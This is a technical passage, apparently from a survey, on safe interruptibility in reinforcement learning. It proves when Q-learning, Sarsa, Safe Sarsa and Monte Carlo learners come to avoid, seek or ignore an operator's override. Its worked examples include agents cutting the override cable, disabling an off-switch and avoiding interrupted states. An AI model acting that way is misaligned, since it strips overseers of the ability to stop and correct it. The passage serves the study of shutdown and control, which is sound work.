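How quickly θ can reach 1 depends on where the interruptions fall. If the operator interrupts a random half of the visits to a state with two actions, the designers could set θ = 1 from the start, so that no interruption ever failed. With ε = 1/√n, the agent would still try the non-greedy action about 500 times on average in the first million visits, always when uninterrupted. Definition 6 permits this, since the designers choose θ_t after I is fixed. Setting θ = 1 from the start doesn't work if the operator interrupts every visit to some state, even if interruptions are rare overall. If the agent reaches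 a cliff edge once a month and the operator presses the button every time, the agent can learn what its actions do there only when an interruption fails.

Designers can also reduce c′. With c′ = 0.01, only 1% of interruptions fail on the first visit to a state, and fewer after that. The proof still works, because multiplying an infinite sum by 0.01 leaves it infinite. But in the difficult case above, the agent would need more than 10^86 visits before it could expect to try the neglected action once. In any training run of realistic length, this override would be as reliable as one that always works, and would prevent the same learning.

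A separate emergency stop that bypasses θ_t would weaken the theory less. If people use it only finitely many times during training, it removes finitely many terms from a divergent sum, which still diverges.

None of this helps if a single failure would be a disaster. The proofs require the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, including the action the override is there to prevent. A robot whose override pulls it back from a cliff must, with probability 1, drive over the edge infinitely many times. Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018), in *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning*, raise a related problem about agents that never stop exploring, and argue that the probability of such actions should be zero in the limit. If the fall destroys the robot, the theorem does not apply, because it requires that the robot can always get from any state to any other. The guarantee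 suits overrides that prevent expensive but recoverable mistakes, such as getting a robot wet. Where a mistake would be irreversible, designers should make the override fully reliable and accept that the agent will not learn what its own actions would have done there.

Riedl and Harrison (2017) argue in *Enter the Matrix* that designers have to find the right schedule by experiment, which limits the method's use. This is wrong about the theorem, since Proposition 11 gives explicit formulas. It is a fairer criticism of the method in practice, because someone still has to choose constants that let the agent explore enough in the time available.

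Riedl and Harrison's own proposal doesn't require any interruptions to fail. When someone presses the button, the physical robot always stops, and the software switches the agent's sensors and controls to a simulation of the same task, where the agent keeps acting and collecting reward. In principle, this lets the agent continue to explore while the robot is stopped. However, the simulation has to be very accurate. Riedl and Harrison warn that if the task were noticeably harder in the simulation, the agent might associate the button with worse results, and if it were easier, the agent might learn to get itself interrupted.

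### How fast θ_t can rise

Orseau and Armstrong end their paper by asking whether the probability of interruption could rise to 1 faster without losing all convergence guarantees. The Borel–Cantelli lemma gives much of the answer for a state where I is always 1 in a finite Markov decision process. If the interruption policy never takes some action, the sum of ε·(1 − θ) over all visits must diverge. In Proposition 11, ε and 1 − θ shrink at the same rate, but designers could choose different rates for them.

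For instance, 1 − θ could fall as 1/n if exploration declined only as 1/log n. The sum of 1/(n·log n) diverges, so the agent would still try every action infinitely often. But the sum grows very slowly. With two actions, the expected number of tries is about 2.1 after a million visits and 2.3 after a billion. Over any period that matters, a schedule that guarantees infinite exploration can therefore be almost indistinguishable from one that doesn't.

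The probability that an interruption fails, 1 − θ, cannot fall much faster than 1/n. If it fell as 1/n^1.1, the failure probabilities would have a finite sum, and the base policy would act in that state only finitely many times. That is too few for the proofs, however much the agent explored on those occasions.

Åslund and colleagues reach the rate 1/n in a different way, by proving that θ can rise as 1 − c′/n(s) if the base policy never stops exploring. They want the agent to keep exploring anyway, because someone who feeds false information to a fully greedy agent can predict what it will do. For example, false traffic reports could send a self-driving car down a forest road into an ambush. But a base policy that explores forever never becomes greedy, so it is not int-GLIE, and it generally falls slightly short of the optimal policy that Definition 6 requires.

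Another possibility, suggested by El Mhamdi and colleagues, is to store past experiences and learn from them repeatedly, to compensate for the extra exploration that safe interruptibility requires. This would not change which sums diverge, but it could help the learner get more from a handful of tries.

These calculations all concern learners that need to try each action infinitely often in a finite set of states. The condition on θ_t is stricter for Monte Carlo learners that reweight interrupted episodes, since a whole episode has to remain usable. Orseau and Armstrong use θ_t = 1 − 1/log(t + 1) for their universal agent, which has to cope with environments that never return to the same state, and even this schedule required them to make the agent explore more often.

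## Q-learning: why interruptions leave the learned values unchanged

An agent that keeps exploring despite interruptions still gets an uneven supply of data, with plenty about the actions the operator favours and little about the others. Q-learning's estimates settle at the same values however uneven the supply is. This is the basis of Theorem 14, in which Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in the strong sense if

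- the environment is a finite MDP in which the agent can get from any state to any other (a communicating MDP);
- the rewards stay within fixed bounds;
- for each state-action pair, the learning rates add up to infinity, while their squares add up to a finite number;
- the interruptible policy is int-GLIE; and
- θ_t tends to 1 in every state.

The learning rates α must have an infinite sum, and their squares must have a finite sum. A common choice is α = 1/N, where N counts how often the agent has taken that action in that state. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, and the sum of the squares is about 1.64. If α stayed at 0.1, the squares would have an infinite sum, and random results would keep shifting the estimate. If α fell as 1/N², the rates would have a finite sum, and the first target would keep half its weight forever.

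Q-learning also needs exploration to converge. Singh and colleagues set the learning rate for a state-action pair to zero at every step when the agent does not take that action in that state, so the rates can add up to infinity only if the agent does so infinitely often.

### The proof

The proof starts from the Bellman optimality operator, H, which takes any table q of values and produces a new one:

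(Hq)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · the expected value of max_b q(s′, b).

Here r(s, a) is the expected reward, and s′ is the next state. Q\* is the fixed point of H, the only table that H leaves unchanged. The formula does not depend on the agent's policy, because the environment determines the rewards and transitions, and the maximum covers every available action, whichever one the agent takes next. Interruptions therefore cannot change H or its fixed point Q\*.

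Orseau and Armstrong's Lemma 13 omits the discount factor γ. This must be a slip, since their update rule includes it and the proof fails without it. In the two-state example from Theorem 8, the value of s1 without γ would have to equal itself plus 2.

With γ in place, H is a contraction, which means that it brings any two tables closer together. If H acts on tables q and q′, the rewards cancel, and the two maxima cannot differ by more than the largest difference between matching entries. Therefore

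the largest entry of |Hq − Hq′| ≤ γ · the largest entry of |q − q′|.

Applying H repeatedly makes any starting table converge to Q\*. In the two-state example, γ = 0.5, so each application at least halves the largest error. If the table starts with all zeros, the entry for action a in s1 becomes 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and converges to 2.

A learner cannot apply H directly, because it has no access to the expected rewards or transition probabilities and gets only one sample at a time. But when the agent takes action a in state s, the environment returns r and s′ with the same probabilities whether the base policy or the interruption policy chose a. Q-learning's target, r + γ·max_b Q(s′, b), therefore equals (HQ)(s, a) on average in both cases.

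A convergence theorem by Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh, in *Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, covers this kind of noisy process. Let Δ be the error in an entry, Q(s, a) − Q\*(s, a), and let F be the target minus Q\*(s, a). Each update then has the form

new Δ = (1 − α)·Δ + α·F.

Because H is a contraction, the average of F is at most γ times the largest error in the table. The bounded rewards limit the variance of F. Jaakkola and colleagues prove that under these bounds and the two learning-rate conditions, every error tends to 0 with probability 1, so the table converges to Q\*.

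The last step of the proof is to show that correct values lead to good choices. With finitely many states and actions, there is a smallest gap between the value of a best action and that of an inferior one. Once every estimate is within less than half that gap of its true value, the greedy action in every state is optimal. The base policy becomes greedy in the limit, so its probability of acting randomly tends to 0. It keeps learning after the hypothetical disconnection in Definition 6, but by then the learning rates are so small that the table hardly changes over the period that matters under discounting. The difference in value between the base policy and π\* therefore tends to 0, and θ_t tends to 1 by assumption. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) also derives the optimality of the greedy policy from the convergence of the table, in a setting without interruptions.

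Nearly all of this argument is older than the idea of safe interruptibility. Singh and colleagues note that Q-learning requires little of the policy that generates its data beyond infinite exploration. Even an agent that always moves at random will learn Q\*. In the proof, interruptions only change the policy that generates the data.

*Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) proves part of this argument, the convergence of Q-learning, in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The theorem assumes a fixed policy, so it would cover an agent that moves at random and faces a constant probability of interruption below 1. It does not cover the learner in Theorem 14, whose policy changes with θ_t, ε and the Q-table. Zhang lists Q-learning with a changing policy among the harder cases still to formalise.

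### The two-state example again

In the example from Theorem 8, interruptions in s2 force b, which pays 0 there instead of 1. Since the optimal policy earns 2 from either state, the correct values are

- Q\*(s1, a) = 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2;
- Q\*(s1, b) = 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9;
- Q\*(s2, a) = 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2;
- Q\*(s2, b) = 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.

None of these values depends on θ. Q\*(s1, b) is 1.9, higher than the 1.8 an agent earns by staying in s1 forever, because it is the value of taking b once and acting optimally afterwards. Q\*(s1, a) is 0.1 higher than Q\*(s1, b), so the greedy choice in s1 is correct once both estimates are less than 0.05 from their true values.

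Suppose the agent is learning with α = 0.1, and its current estimates are 1.6 for a and 1.5 for b in s1, and 1.4 for a and 0.4 for b in s2. The agent takes a in s1, receives 1 and reaches s2. The target is 1 + 0.5 × 1.4 = 1.7, so Q(s1, a) rises from 1.6 to 1.61. This update uses the best estimate in s2, so it is the same whether or not an interruption follows.

Now the override forces b, and the agent receives 0 and returns to s1. The target is 0 + 0.5 × 1.61 = 0.805, so Q(s2, b) rises from 0.4 to about 0.44, which is closer to its true value of 1. Q(s2, a) is still 1.4. The agent missed a reward and a chance to learn about a, but the interruption did not make either estimate less accurate.

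If θ = 1 from the start and all Q-values start at 0, the agent never takes a in s2, so Q(s2, a) stays at 0. The other values settle at Q(s1, a) = 1.45, Q(s1, b) = 1.8 and Q(s2, b) = 0.9. The agent then stays in s1, as it would under the int-optimal policy.

### The update has to credit the executed action

One condition is implicit in the notation. In the update rule, a is the action the agent executed, which may differ from the one the base policy would have chosen.

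Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study a version of Q-learning in which the learner supplies a policy, but the chosen action may be changed before it reaches the environment. The learner then observes which action was executed and updates the Q-value for that action. They prove that the Q-values converge to those of the unmodified environment if the agent executes every action in every state infinitely often. The theorem covers many other kinds of action change besides interruptions.

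Suppose the two-state learner instead records the action it intended. When it chooses a in s2 and the override substitutes b, it records the reward of 0 under a. The average reward recorded for a in s2 is now 1 − θ, which tends to 0 as θ tends to 1, so in the learner's data a usually fails in s2. The override has become part of the transition, as in the original warehouse problem, where the environment itself shut the robot down.

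| What the learner does | Q(s1, a) | Q(s1, b) | Q(s2, a) | Q(s2, b) | Choice in s1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credits the executed action and explores forever | 2 | 1.9 | 2 | 1 | a |
| Credits the intended action, with θ tending to 1 | 1.45 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | b |
| Credits the executed action, but with θ = 1 from the start and a table of zeros | 1.45 | 1.8 | 0 | 0.9 | b |

In the second row, the learner still runs Q-learning, meets the learning-rate conditions and explores forever, but it converges to the values of the wrong problem. Programmers could easily cause this by accident. If the override is a separate layer of software between the learner and the motors, the training log might store the intended actions the learner sends to that layer instead of the executed ones.

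Recording the action the agent chose, rather than the one it executed, is sometimes better. Langlois and Everitt tested Q-learning in a small grid where the agent can drink a bottle of whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves become random. The agent drank the whisky because Q-learning updated the value of the moves it actually made, so the randomness did not lower the learned value of drinking. If it had recorded the moves it chose instead, it would have learned to leave the bottle alone. Designers therefore have to decide which disturbances the agent should ignore, such as an operator's override, and which it should plan for, such as damage to its own motors.

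The learner's state also has to include the stop signal. Suppose random gusts of wind hit the robot half the time and make it drop its box. Carrying the box earns a reward of 1 in calm air and 0 in a gust. The operator sees each gust coming and interrupts. If the learner's state leaves out both the wind and the signal, then as θ_t approaches 1, almost all its data about carrying come from calm air. It therefore estimates the immediate reward at close to 1, when the true average is 0.5. Orseau and Armstrong's conditions exclude this case, because in their MDP theorems the initiation function depends only on the current state. A learner whose state includes the signal keeps separate values for carrying with the signal on and with it off, and both can be correct.

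### The same point, one update at a time

Q-learning also meets the step-by-step condition of El Mhamdi and colleagues, under which θ must not affect the update once the table, the state and the executed action are given. They call a learning rule neutral if its update formula does not use θ and its data do not depend on θ once the state, the action and the table are known. Q-learning is neutral because its data consist of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. A learner that credits the intended action is not neutral, because its reward for a given entry depends on whether the override took effect.

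The fixed points of a neutral rule are therefore the same for every θ. This result is weaker than Theorem 14 because it doesn't establish that the learner reaches any fixed point, let alone the best one.

Interruptions can affect the data Q-learners learn from when several share an environment and each records only its own action. El Mhamdi and colleagues consider two agents that each pick 0 or 1 and earn a reward of 1 if they match. Suppose the second agent's Q-table gives 1 the higher value, and interruptions also force it to pick 1. When the first agent picks 0, it earns the reward only if the second is not interrupted, explores and picks 0, which has a probability of (1 − θ)·ε/2. With ε = 0.1, that is 5% if θ = 0 and 0.5% if θ = 0.9. The first agent's data about its own action therefore depend on θ, even though both agents use Q-learning and update the values of the actions they executed.

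### No reason to protect the stop button

People often object that this approach gives the agent no reason to keep the stop mechanism working. We can use the learned values to check how far this is true.

Add a third action to s1 that cuts the cable to the override. Suppose it otherwise works like a, except that it costs k in reward. Its value is

Q\*(s1, cut) = 1 − k + 0.5 × 2 = 2 − k.

If k = 0, cutting the cable has the same value as a, and Orseau and Armstrong let the greedy policy break ties arbitrarily. In practice, the agent would take whichever action had the slightly higher estimated value. The trained agent leaves the cable alone if cutting it loses 0.01, and cuts it if doing so gains 0.01, perhaps because the cable lies across a shortcut.

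An agent that planned for interruptions would behave much worse. With θ close to 1, it can earn at most 1.8 from s1 while the override works, so it would accept a loss of almost 0.2 to cut the cable permanently. Q-learning removes this incentive entirely, but it doesn't give the agent an incentive to keep the override working.

If nobody can repair the cable, the MDP is no longer communicating, and Theorem 14 does not apply. If the cable can be repaired, exploration requires the agent to cut it infinitely often, just as it requires the robot at the cliff to keep driving over the edge. Designers who want the override to keep working throughout training therefore have to put the cable out of the agent's reach.

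Langlois and Everitt also ran Q-learning in the off-switch environment from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, where the agent can disable the switch by pressing a button. After 100 million training steps, the learned policy moved the agent away from the button. This agrees with the theory, but the test is easy because the button is off the direct route to the goal, so pressing it wastes time. The experiment does not test Q-learning with a button on the shortest path.

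Soares and colleagues require more of a corrigible agent than safe interruptibility. The agent must tolerate correction and must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should also tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least report the fault, and it must preserve its programmers' ability to correct it when it builds new systems or modifies itself. Safe interruptibility removes one motive for resistance and deception, but it gives the agent no motive to repair the button, report a fault or preserve anyone's control. Arbital's *Utility indifference* likewise requires an agent to want to preserve its button, and not to try to prevent or cause the button's use.

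The same weakness affects the compensatory rewards that Soares and colleagues studied. They imagine an agent that writes control software for heavy machinery on a building site. They prove that if its rewards make it indifferent to shutdown, it will not give up even the smallest amount of task performance to make the machines obey a stop command, however bad the result would be if someone pressed the shutdown button. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, treat interruptibility as a variant of this indifference method and repeat the objection.

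Q-learning does avoid another fault of those compensatory rewards. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that receives 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Their method of compensation makes the agent value every plan as if the button would stay unpressed. The agent therefore values watching the coin at 5, but building an arm that presses the button after tails at 10, since an unpressed button would then mean heads. Q-learning's values reflect the real transition probabilities, under which the coin still lands tails half the time, so both plans are worth 5 before subtracting any reward lost by building the arm.

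Indifference also means that a smaller penalty can stop the agent from avoiding interruptions. In the cable example, a penalty of 0.01 is enough to stop a fully trained Q-learner from cutting the cable, if cutting brings no other benefit. An agent that planned for interruptions would need a penalty of about 0.2, and designers would have to work out that figure for each task. Soares and colleagues distrust penalties because an agent that gains from misbehaving still has an incentive to look for a way to do it that the penalty does not cover. That argument has less force for a Q-learner, which gains nothing by escaping interruptions. However, the penalty must still outweigh any other benefit of cutting the cable, such as the shortcut.

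Carey and Everitt discuss a more thorough remedy, causal indifference. The agent chooses a plan that does well whether or not a stop instruction arrives, and ignores its own influence on whether one arrives. Such an agent has a reason to keep its stop mechanism working and to avoid building machines that ignore it. But the designers need a second reward function that describes a good shutdown, which Q-learning under Theorem 14 does not require. The agent also still has no incentive to give the human the information needed to decide when to stop it.

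## Sarsa: why it learns to avoid interruptions, and the change that prevents it

Sarsa also learns the optimal policy if nobody interrupts it. Singh and colleagues proved this for GLIE policies, under the same conditions on the environment, rewards and learning rates as for Q-learning. Their proof compares the targets that the two rules would use after the same step. Sarsa's target equals Q-learning's target plus

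C = γ·[Q(s′, a′) − max_b Q(s′, b)],

where a′ is the next action the agent takes. C is zero when a′ is the greedy action, and otherwise it is usually negative. Sarsa's values are therefore a little too low while the agent explores. As exploration declines, a′ is almost always greedy, so C tends to 0 on average and the two rules converge to the same values.

Interruptions, unlike exploration, don't fade. Since θ_t rises to 1, the average of C in an interrupted state settles at a negative number, unless the interruption policy chooses an action as good as the greedy one. This loss then lowers Sarsa's value estimate for whatever action led to that state.

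### What the interrupted learner converges to

Orseau and Armstrong describe interrupted Sarsa with an operator like the one they use for Q-learning, except that the next action comes from the interruptible policy:

(H_INT q)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · the expected value of q(s′, a′), with a′ drawn from INT^θ(π).

Once exploration has died out, the base policy always takes the greedy action. The fixed point of the operator is then the table Q for which

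Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · the expected value of [θ·I(s′)·Q(s′, π^INT) + (1 − θ·I(s′))·max_b Q(s′, b)].

Here Q(s′, π^INT) is the average of the entries for s′, weighted by the interruption policy's probabilities.

For a constant θ, these are the values of the int-optimal policy, because the override chooses the next action with probability θ·I(s′) and the base policy makes the best choice it can otherwise.

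Lemma 16 establishes that the operator pulls any table q towards this fixed point, apart from an error that dies away:

the largest entry of |H_INT q − Q| ≤ γ · the largest entry of |q − Q| + c_t, where c_t tends to 0.

Call the largest entry of |q − Q| the distance D. The rewards cancel, and what remains is γ times a difference between next-state values. Averaging over next states cannot make this difference larger than it is in the worst state, so it is enough to consider one state s′, where the difference has two parts:

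- With weight θ·I(s′), the interruption policy chooses. It uses the same probabilities for both tables, so the two averages differ by at most D.
- With weight 1 − θ·I(s′), the base policy chooses. Its ε-greedy average over q differs from the maximum of q by at most ε times the spread of the entries, and the maxima of q and Q differ by at most D.

The weights add up to 1, so the total is at most D plus a term proportional to ε. Multiplying by γ gives the lemma.

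The printed proof does not account for the fixed point moving as θ_t changes at every step. It is easily repaired by taking the fixed point for θ = 1 as the target and treating the difference between θ_t and 1 as more noise. This difference changes a next-state value by at most (1 − θ_t) times the spread of the entries. Bounded rewards keep the spread bounded, so this term also tends to 0 as θ_t tends to 1 and can go into c_t.

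The original form of the convergence theorem used for Q-learning does not allow the error term c_t. Singh and colleagues extended the theorem to allow such errors because they needed this to handle Sarsa's exploration. With that extension and infinite exploration, the interrupted Sarsa table converges to the fixed point for θ = 1.

### Sarsa in the two-state example

Theorem 15 states that Sarsa is not safely interruptible, even in the weak sense. The proof uses the example from Theorem 8, in which the override forces b in s2 and makes the agent lose a reward of 1.

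With θ = 1, suppose that b is the greedy action in s1. The fixed-point equation then gives

- Q(s1, b) = 0.9 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 1.8;
- Q(s2, a) = 1 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 1.9;
- Q(s2, b) = 0 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9;
- Q(s1, a) = 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.45.

Since 1.8 is greater than 1.45, b is indeed greedy in s1. The solution is unique because the operator is a contraction. Sarsa therefore learns to choose b and avoid the state where people interrupt it.

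Only the last of the four values uses the override. Sarsa still ranks a above b in s2, by 1.9 to 0.9, so it would act correctly there if it had control. Langlois and Everitt observe that Sarsa in general takes account of changes to its later actions but ignores changes to the current one. If someone tested the trained agent by placing it in s2 and disconnecting the override, they would see it take the right action and might conclude that the interruptions had done no harm.

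If the override is disconnected while the agent is in s1, the optimal policy earns 2 and Sarsa's base policy earns 1.8, a gap of 0.2. In s2 they earn 2 and 1.9, a gap of 0.1. Sarsa keeps exploring, so unlike the int-optimal agent it returns to s2, but less and less often and for only one step each time. The average gap therefore tends to 0.2.

No sequence θ_t that tends to 1 prevents this. The override acts only in s2, so it can't stop the agent from trying both actions in s1, and every such sequence leads to the same two values there. A slow schedule wouldn't delay the problem for long, because avoidance becomes the better choice once θ exceeds 0.3. If c′ = 1, the schedule based on visit counts passes that level on the third visit to s2, and the logarithmic schedule does so at the fifth time step.

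A single update shows the effect. This example uses the same estimates as the Q-learning one, 1.6 for a in s1, 1.4 for a in s2 and 0.4 for b in s2, with α = 0.1. The agent takes a in s1, receives a reward of 1, and reaches s2, where the override forces b. Sarsa's target is 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.2, so Q(s1, a) falls from 1.6 to 1.56, whereas Q-learning raised it to 1.61.

The habit also persists after the interruptions stop. Suppose α = 1/N, where N counts the tries of an action in a state, and the agent has tried a in s1 1,000 times, with an average target of 1.45. With ε = 1/√n, those tries take about a million visits to s1. If someone then permanently disconnects the override, each new try of a has a target of about 1 + 0.5 × 1.9 = 1.95, but the average rises above 1.8 only after about 2,300 more tries. The agent takes a in s1 only when it explores, so those tries would take about ten million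 more visits.

### Safe Sarsa

Orseau and Armstrong's repair, which they call Safe Sarsa, changes one term. The new value of Q(s, a) is

(1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·Q(s′, ã)], with ã drawn from the base policy in s′.

Ordinary Sarsa uses the action that the agent executes in s′. In Safe Sarsa, each step goes as follows:

1. The agent executes a in s, whether the base policy or the override chose it, and observes r and s′.
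2. The software draws an action ã from the base policy for s′.
3. It updates the entry for s and a, using Q(s′, ã) in the target.
4. The interruptible policy chooses the action that the agent executes in s′, which may differ from ã.

The override works as before, and the learner still credits the reward to the executed action. The learner uses the action ã only to estimate what would follow if the base policy had control, and the robot never executes it.

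The update must therefore change the entry for the action the agent executed, for the reasons given for Q-learning, but the target must use a next action ã drawn from the base policy. A training log that contains only executed actions is enough, because the software can draw ã itself. The log doesn't need to record when interruptions happened.

Orseau and Armstrong describe the new draw as necessary only when the agent is interrupted, because otherwise the executed action already comes from the base policy. This is correct in their framework, where the initiation function does not depend on the action the agent is about to take. It can fail with a safety filter that interrupts only when the intended action looks dangerous. Suppose the base policy chooses a dangerous action half the time and a harmless one otherwise, and the filter blocks every dangerous choice. The uninterrupted steps then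 always supply the harmless action, and the new draws on interrupted steps supply the dangerous one half the time. The dangerous action therefore appears in a quarter of the targets instead of half. Langlois and Everitt avoid this by drawing a new ã at every step.

### Why the repair works

By Theorem 17, Safe Sarsa is safely interruptible in the strong sense, under the same conditions as Q-learning. Its operator is

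(H_safe q)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · the expected value of q(s′, ã), with ã drawn from the base policy.

θ, I and the interruption policy do not appear in it. This is the operator of ordinary Sarsa with nobody interrupting, so the proof by Singh and colleagues applies almost unchanged. As ε falls, H_safe approaches the Q-learning operator H, and the table converges to Q\*. The rest of the proof is the same as for Q-learning.

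In the two-state example, the values are again the ones that Q-learning finds:

| Learner, with θ tending to 1 | Q(s1, a) | Q(s1, b) | Q(s2, a) | Q(s2, b) | Choice in s1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarsa | 1.45 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 0.9 | b |
| Safe Sarsa | 2 | 1.9 | 2 | 1 | a |

In the single update above, Safe Sarsa would most likely draw action a in s2 and raise Q(s1, a) to 1.61, as Q-learning does. If it drew action b while exploring, it would make the same update as ordinary Sarsa, but such draws become rare as ε falls.

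Safe Sarsa depends more than Q-learning does on exploration declining over time, because the values in its table include the effects of the base policy's own random moves. If the base policy kept exploring at a constant rate above 60% in this example, Safe Sarsa would prefer b in s1, because a random move in s2 often makes it miss a reward. Below that rate it would prefer a, and interruptions don't change the threshold.

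### Is Safe Sarsa still on-policy?

Researchers disagree about what kind of learner Safe Sarsa is, and therefore about why some learners are safely interruptible. Orseau and Armstrong present both of their positive results for Markov decision processes as uses of off-policy learning. *AI Safety Gridworlds* gives the same explanation: off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning are unaffected by which policy generates their data, while on-policy algorithms such as Sarsa are not safely interruptible unless modified. El Mhamdi and colleagues also call off-policy algorithms good candidates for safe interruptibility.

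Langlois and Everitt reject this explanation. They study the same rule under the name Virtual Sarsa, and class it as on-policy because its target uses an action sampled from the current policy and takes no maximum over the table. By that classification, Virtual Sarsa is an on-policy learner that reaches the same result as Q-learning, while two other on-policy learners, ordinary Sarsa and evolution strategies, respond to interruptions in different ways. They conclude that whether a learner is on-policy or off-policy does not predict how it will respond.

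Much of this disagreement is about words. Singh and colleagues call a learner off-policy if it may update its values using hypothetical actions, meaning actions it did not execute. Safe Sarsa is off-policy by this definition because its update uses ã, which is hypothetical whenever an override replaces it. It is also off-policy in the sense used for Q-learning above, since it estimates the value of the base policy from data that the interruptible policy generates. Langlois and Everitt can call it on-policy only if "the policy" means the base policy, even when something else controls the agent.

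Their wider point still holds, though, because the label is too coarse. An agent can depart from its greedy policy by exploring or because of an override, and a learner may take account of either, both or neither. In a variation on the two-state example that separates these cases, b in s1 gives a reward of 0.99 instead of 0.9, the agent explores forever with ε = 0.1, and the override almost always forces a in s2, where a is the better action.

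| Learner | Choice in s1 without interruptions | Choice in s1 with interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | a | a |
| Sarsa | b | a |
| Safe Sarsa | b | b |

Without interruptions, one action in twenty in s2 is a random b that lowers the reward by 1, so going to s2 earns 1.95 over two steps before discounting, while staying in s1 earns 1.98. Sarsa and Safe Sarsa account for their own random moves, so they stay. With the override, the agent almost never takes b in s2, so going there earns almost 2, and Sarsa now goes to s2. It has learned to seek interruptions because they protect it from its own exploration. This cannot happen in the limit under int-GLIE, where exploration decays to zero and no override can improve on the optimal policy, but practical systems often explore at a constant rate.

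Q-learning ignores both exploration and interruptions, while Safe Sarsa ignores only interruptions. Calling both off-policy, or one of them on-policy, hides this difference. Which policy the learner evaluates also matters. A learner that used data from a different policy to estimate the value of the interruptible policy would be off-policy by any definition, but it would still learn to avoid s2, as Sarsa does.

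The experiments in *AI Safety Gridworlds* show how a small change to the target can alter the result. One agent, Rainbow, is a neural-network learner based on Q-learning. Its targets can normally add up the rewards from several executed steps before using its estimates. The researchers limited it to one step because with three it quickly learned to avoid the whisky, which makes the agent's later moves random. Avoiding the whisky was the desired behaviour here, but multi-step targets would let interruptions affect the learned values in the same way.

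Langlois and Everitt's own explanation is therefore better. They argue that whether a learner comes to avoid interruptions depends on the equation its values satisfy in the limit. For the rules considered so far, we only need to check whether the next-state action used in the target depends on the override, which is true of Sarsa but not of Q-learning or Safe Sarsa.

### Overrides that depend on the policy

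In Orseau and Armstrong's theorems about Markov decision processes, the state alone determines when the override acts and what it does. Langlois and Everitt also allow overrides that depend on the agent's policy, such as a supervisor who inspects the policy and steps in if it looks bad. With such overrides, ordinary Sarsa may have no fixed point.

Their example has one state, a discount factor of 0.9 and three actions:

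| Action | Reward | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | the episode ends |
| 2 | −2 | the episode ends |
| 3 | 1 | the agent returns to the same state |

If the policy is certain to choose action 3, the override replaces it with action 2. Otherwise, it does nothing.

A fixed point would be a table together with a policy that is greedy for it. Such a policy never chooses action 2, because action 1 always pays more. Suppose it chooses action 3 with probability p. If p is less than 1, the override does nothing, and

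Q(3) = 1 + 0.9·[(1 − p)·2 + p·Q(3)], so Q(3) = (2.8 − 1.8p)/(1 − 0.9p).

This is 2.8 when p = 0 and rises towards 10 as p approaches 1. It is always more than 2, the value of action 1, so a greedy policy would choose action 3 every time, which contradicts the assumption that p is less than 1. If p = 1, the override forces action 2 on the next step, and Q(3) = 1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8. A greedy policy would then choose action 1, which contradicts the assumption that p = 1.

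Lemma 16 rules this out for overrides that depend only on the state. Its proof averages both tables with the same interruption probabilities. When the override depends on the policy, a tiny change in the table can change the greedy action. This switches the override on or off and makes the next-state value jump, so the operator is no longer a contraction.

The equations in the example have no solution, but this would not affect an ε-greedy learner during training. The learner is never certain to choose action 3, so the override would never act, and the learner's estimate for action 3 would climb towards 10 as exploration declined. The supervisor would step in only if someone then switched exploration off. A more realistic supervisor might act whenever the policy chooses action 3 more than 90% of the time. The equations would still have no solution, but the override would now affect training.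 If the override failed often enough for the learner to keep trying action 3, the estimate for that action would fall while the learner preferred it and rise while the learner preferred action 1, so the learner's preference would keep switching between the two.

Langlois and Everitt also give a proof that ordinary Sarsa converges whenever a fixed point exists, and that the fixed point is then unique. This does not hold for all overrides that depend on the policy. If the override in the example instead replaces action 1 with action 2 whenever the policy is certain to choose action 1, there are two fixed points. In one, Q(3) = 10 and the agent always chooses action 3. In the other, the agent always chooses action 1, and Q(3) = −0.8 because action 3 returns the agent to the same state, where the override would lead to action 2. Which fixed point Sarsa approaches can depend on its initial Q-table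 and its early experience. The proof mistakenly uses the same next-action probabilities for two different Q-tables, although the override may respond to them differently.

The theorems for Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa do not have this problem, because the override does not enter the target. In the original example, with enough exploration, both learners come to value action 3 at 10. A fully greedy agent would then choose action 3 in every episode, and the supervisor would replace it with action 2 every time. The agent would receive −2 per episode, although it could have received 2 by choosing action 1.

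## Monte Carlo learners: when discarding or reweighting interrupted episodes fails

Sarsa learns to avoid interruptions because its target contains one executed action that an override may have chosen. Monte Carlo learners use targets that depend on every later action. They work on tasks that come in episodes, such as games or deliveries, and learn from each episode only after it ends. For each state-action pair in the episode, they add up the rewards that followed the pair's first appearance. This sum is the pair's return, and they estimate the pair's value by averaging its returns so far.

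The textbook chapter *Monte Carlo Methods* explains that the return after an action depends on what the agent does later in the same episode. A learner that averages all its returns therefore estimates the value of the interruptible policy and avoids interruptions for the same reason as Sarsa. The fix for Sarsa cannot be applied here because the target contains no next-action estimate for the designers to replace. They can only discard or reweight episodes.

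### Deleting the interrupted episodes

The obvious idea is to throw away every episode in which someone interrupted the agent. Orseau and Armstrong warn that this is likely to introduce a bias of its own, and a small example shows how. An agent starts in s0, where neither action pays anything immediately:

- Action b leads to a state where the next step always pays 1/2.
- Action a leads to s1. Whatever the agent does there, half the time it receives 2/3 and reaches s4, and half the time it receives nothing and reaches s3. No rewards follow in either case.

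The correct values are γ/2 for b and γ·(½ × 2/3) = γ/3 for a, so the agent should choose b.

Now suppose an operator interrupts the agent whenever it reaches s3, and the designers delete those episodes. In every remaining episode that began with a, the agent received 2/3, so the estimate for a rises to 2γ/3. This is more than γ/2, so the agent switches from b, which never led to an interruption, to a, which leads to one in half of its episodes. The deletion caused this switch, not the interruptions themselves. The agent had already collected all its reward by the time it reached s3, so averaging every episode would have given the correct estimate of γ/3.

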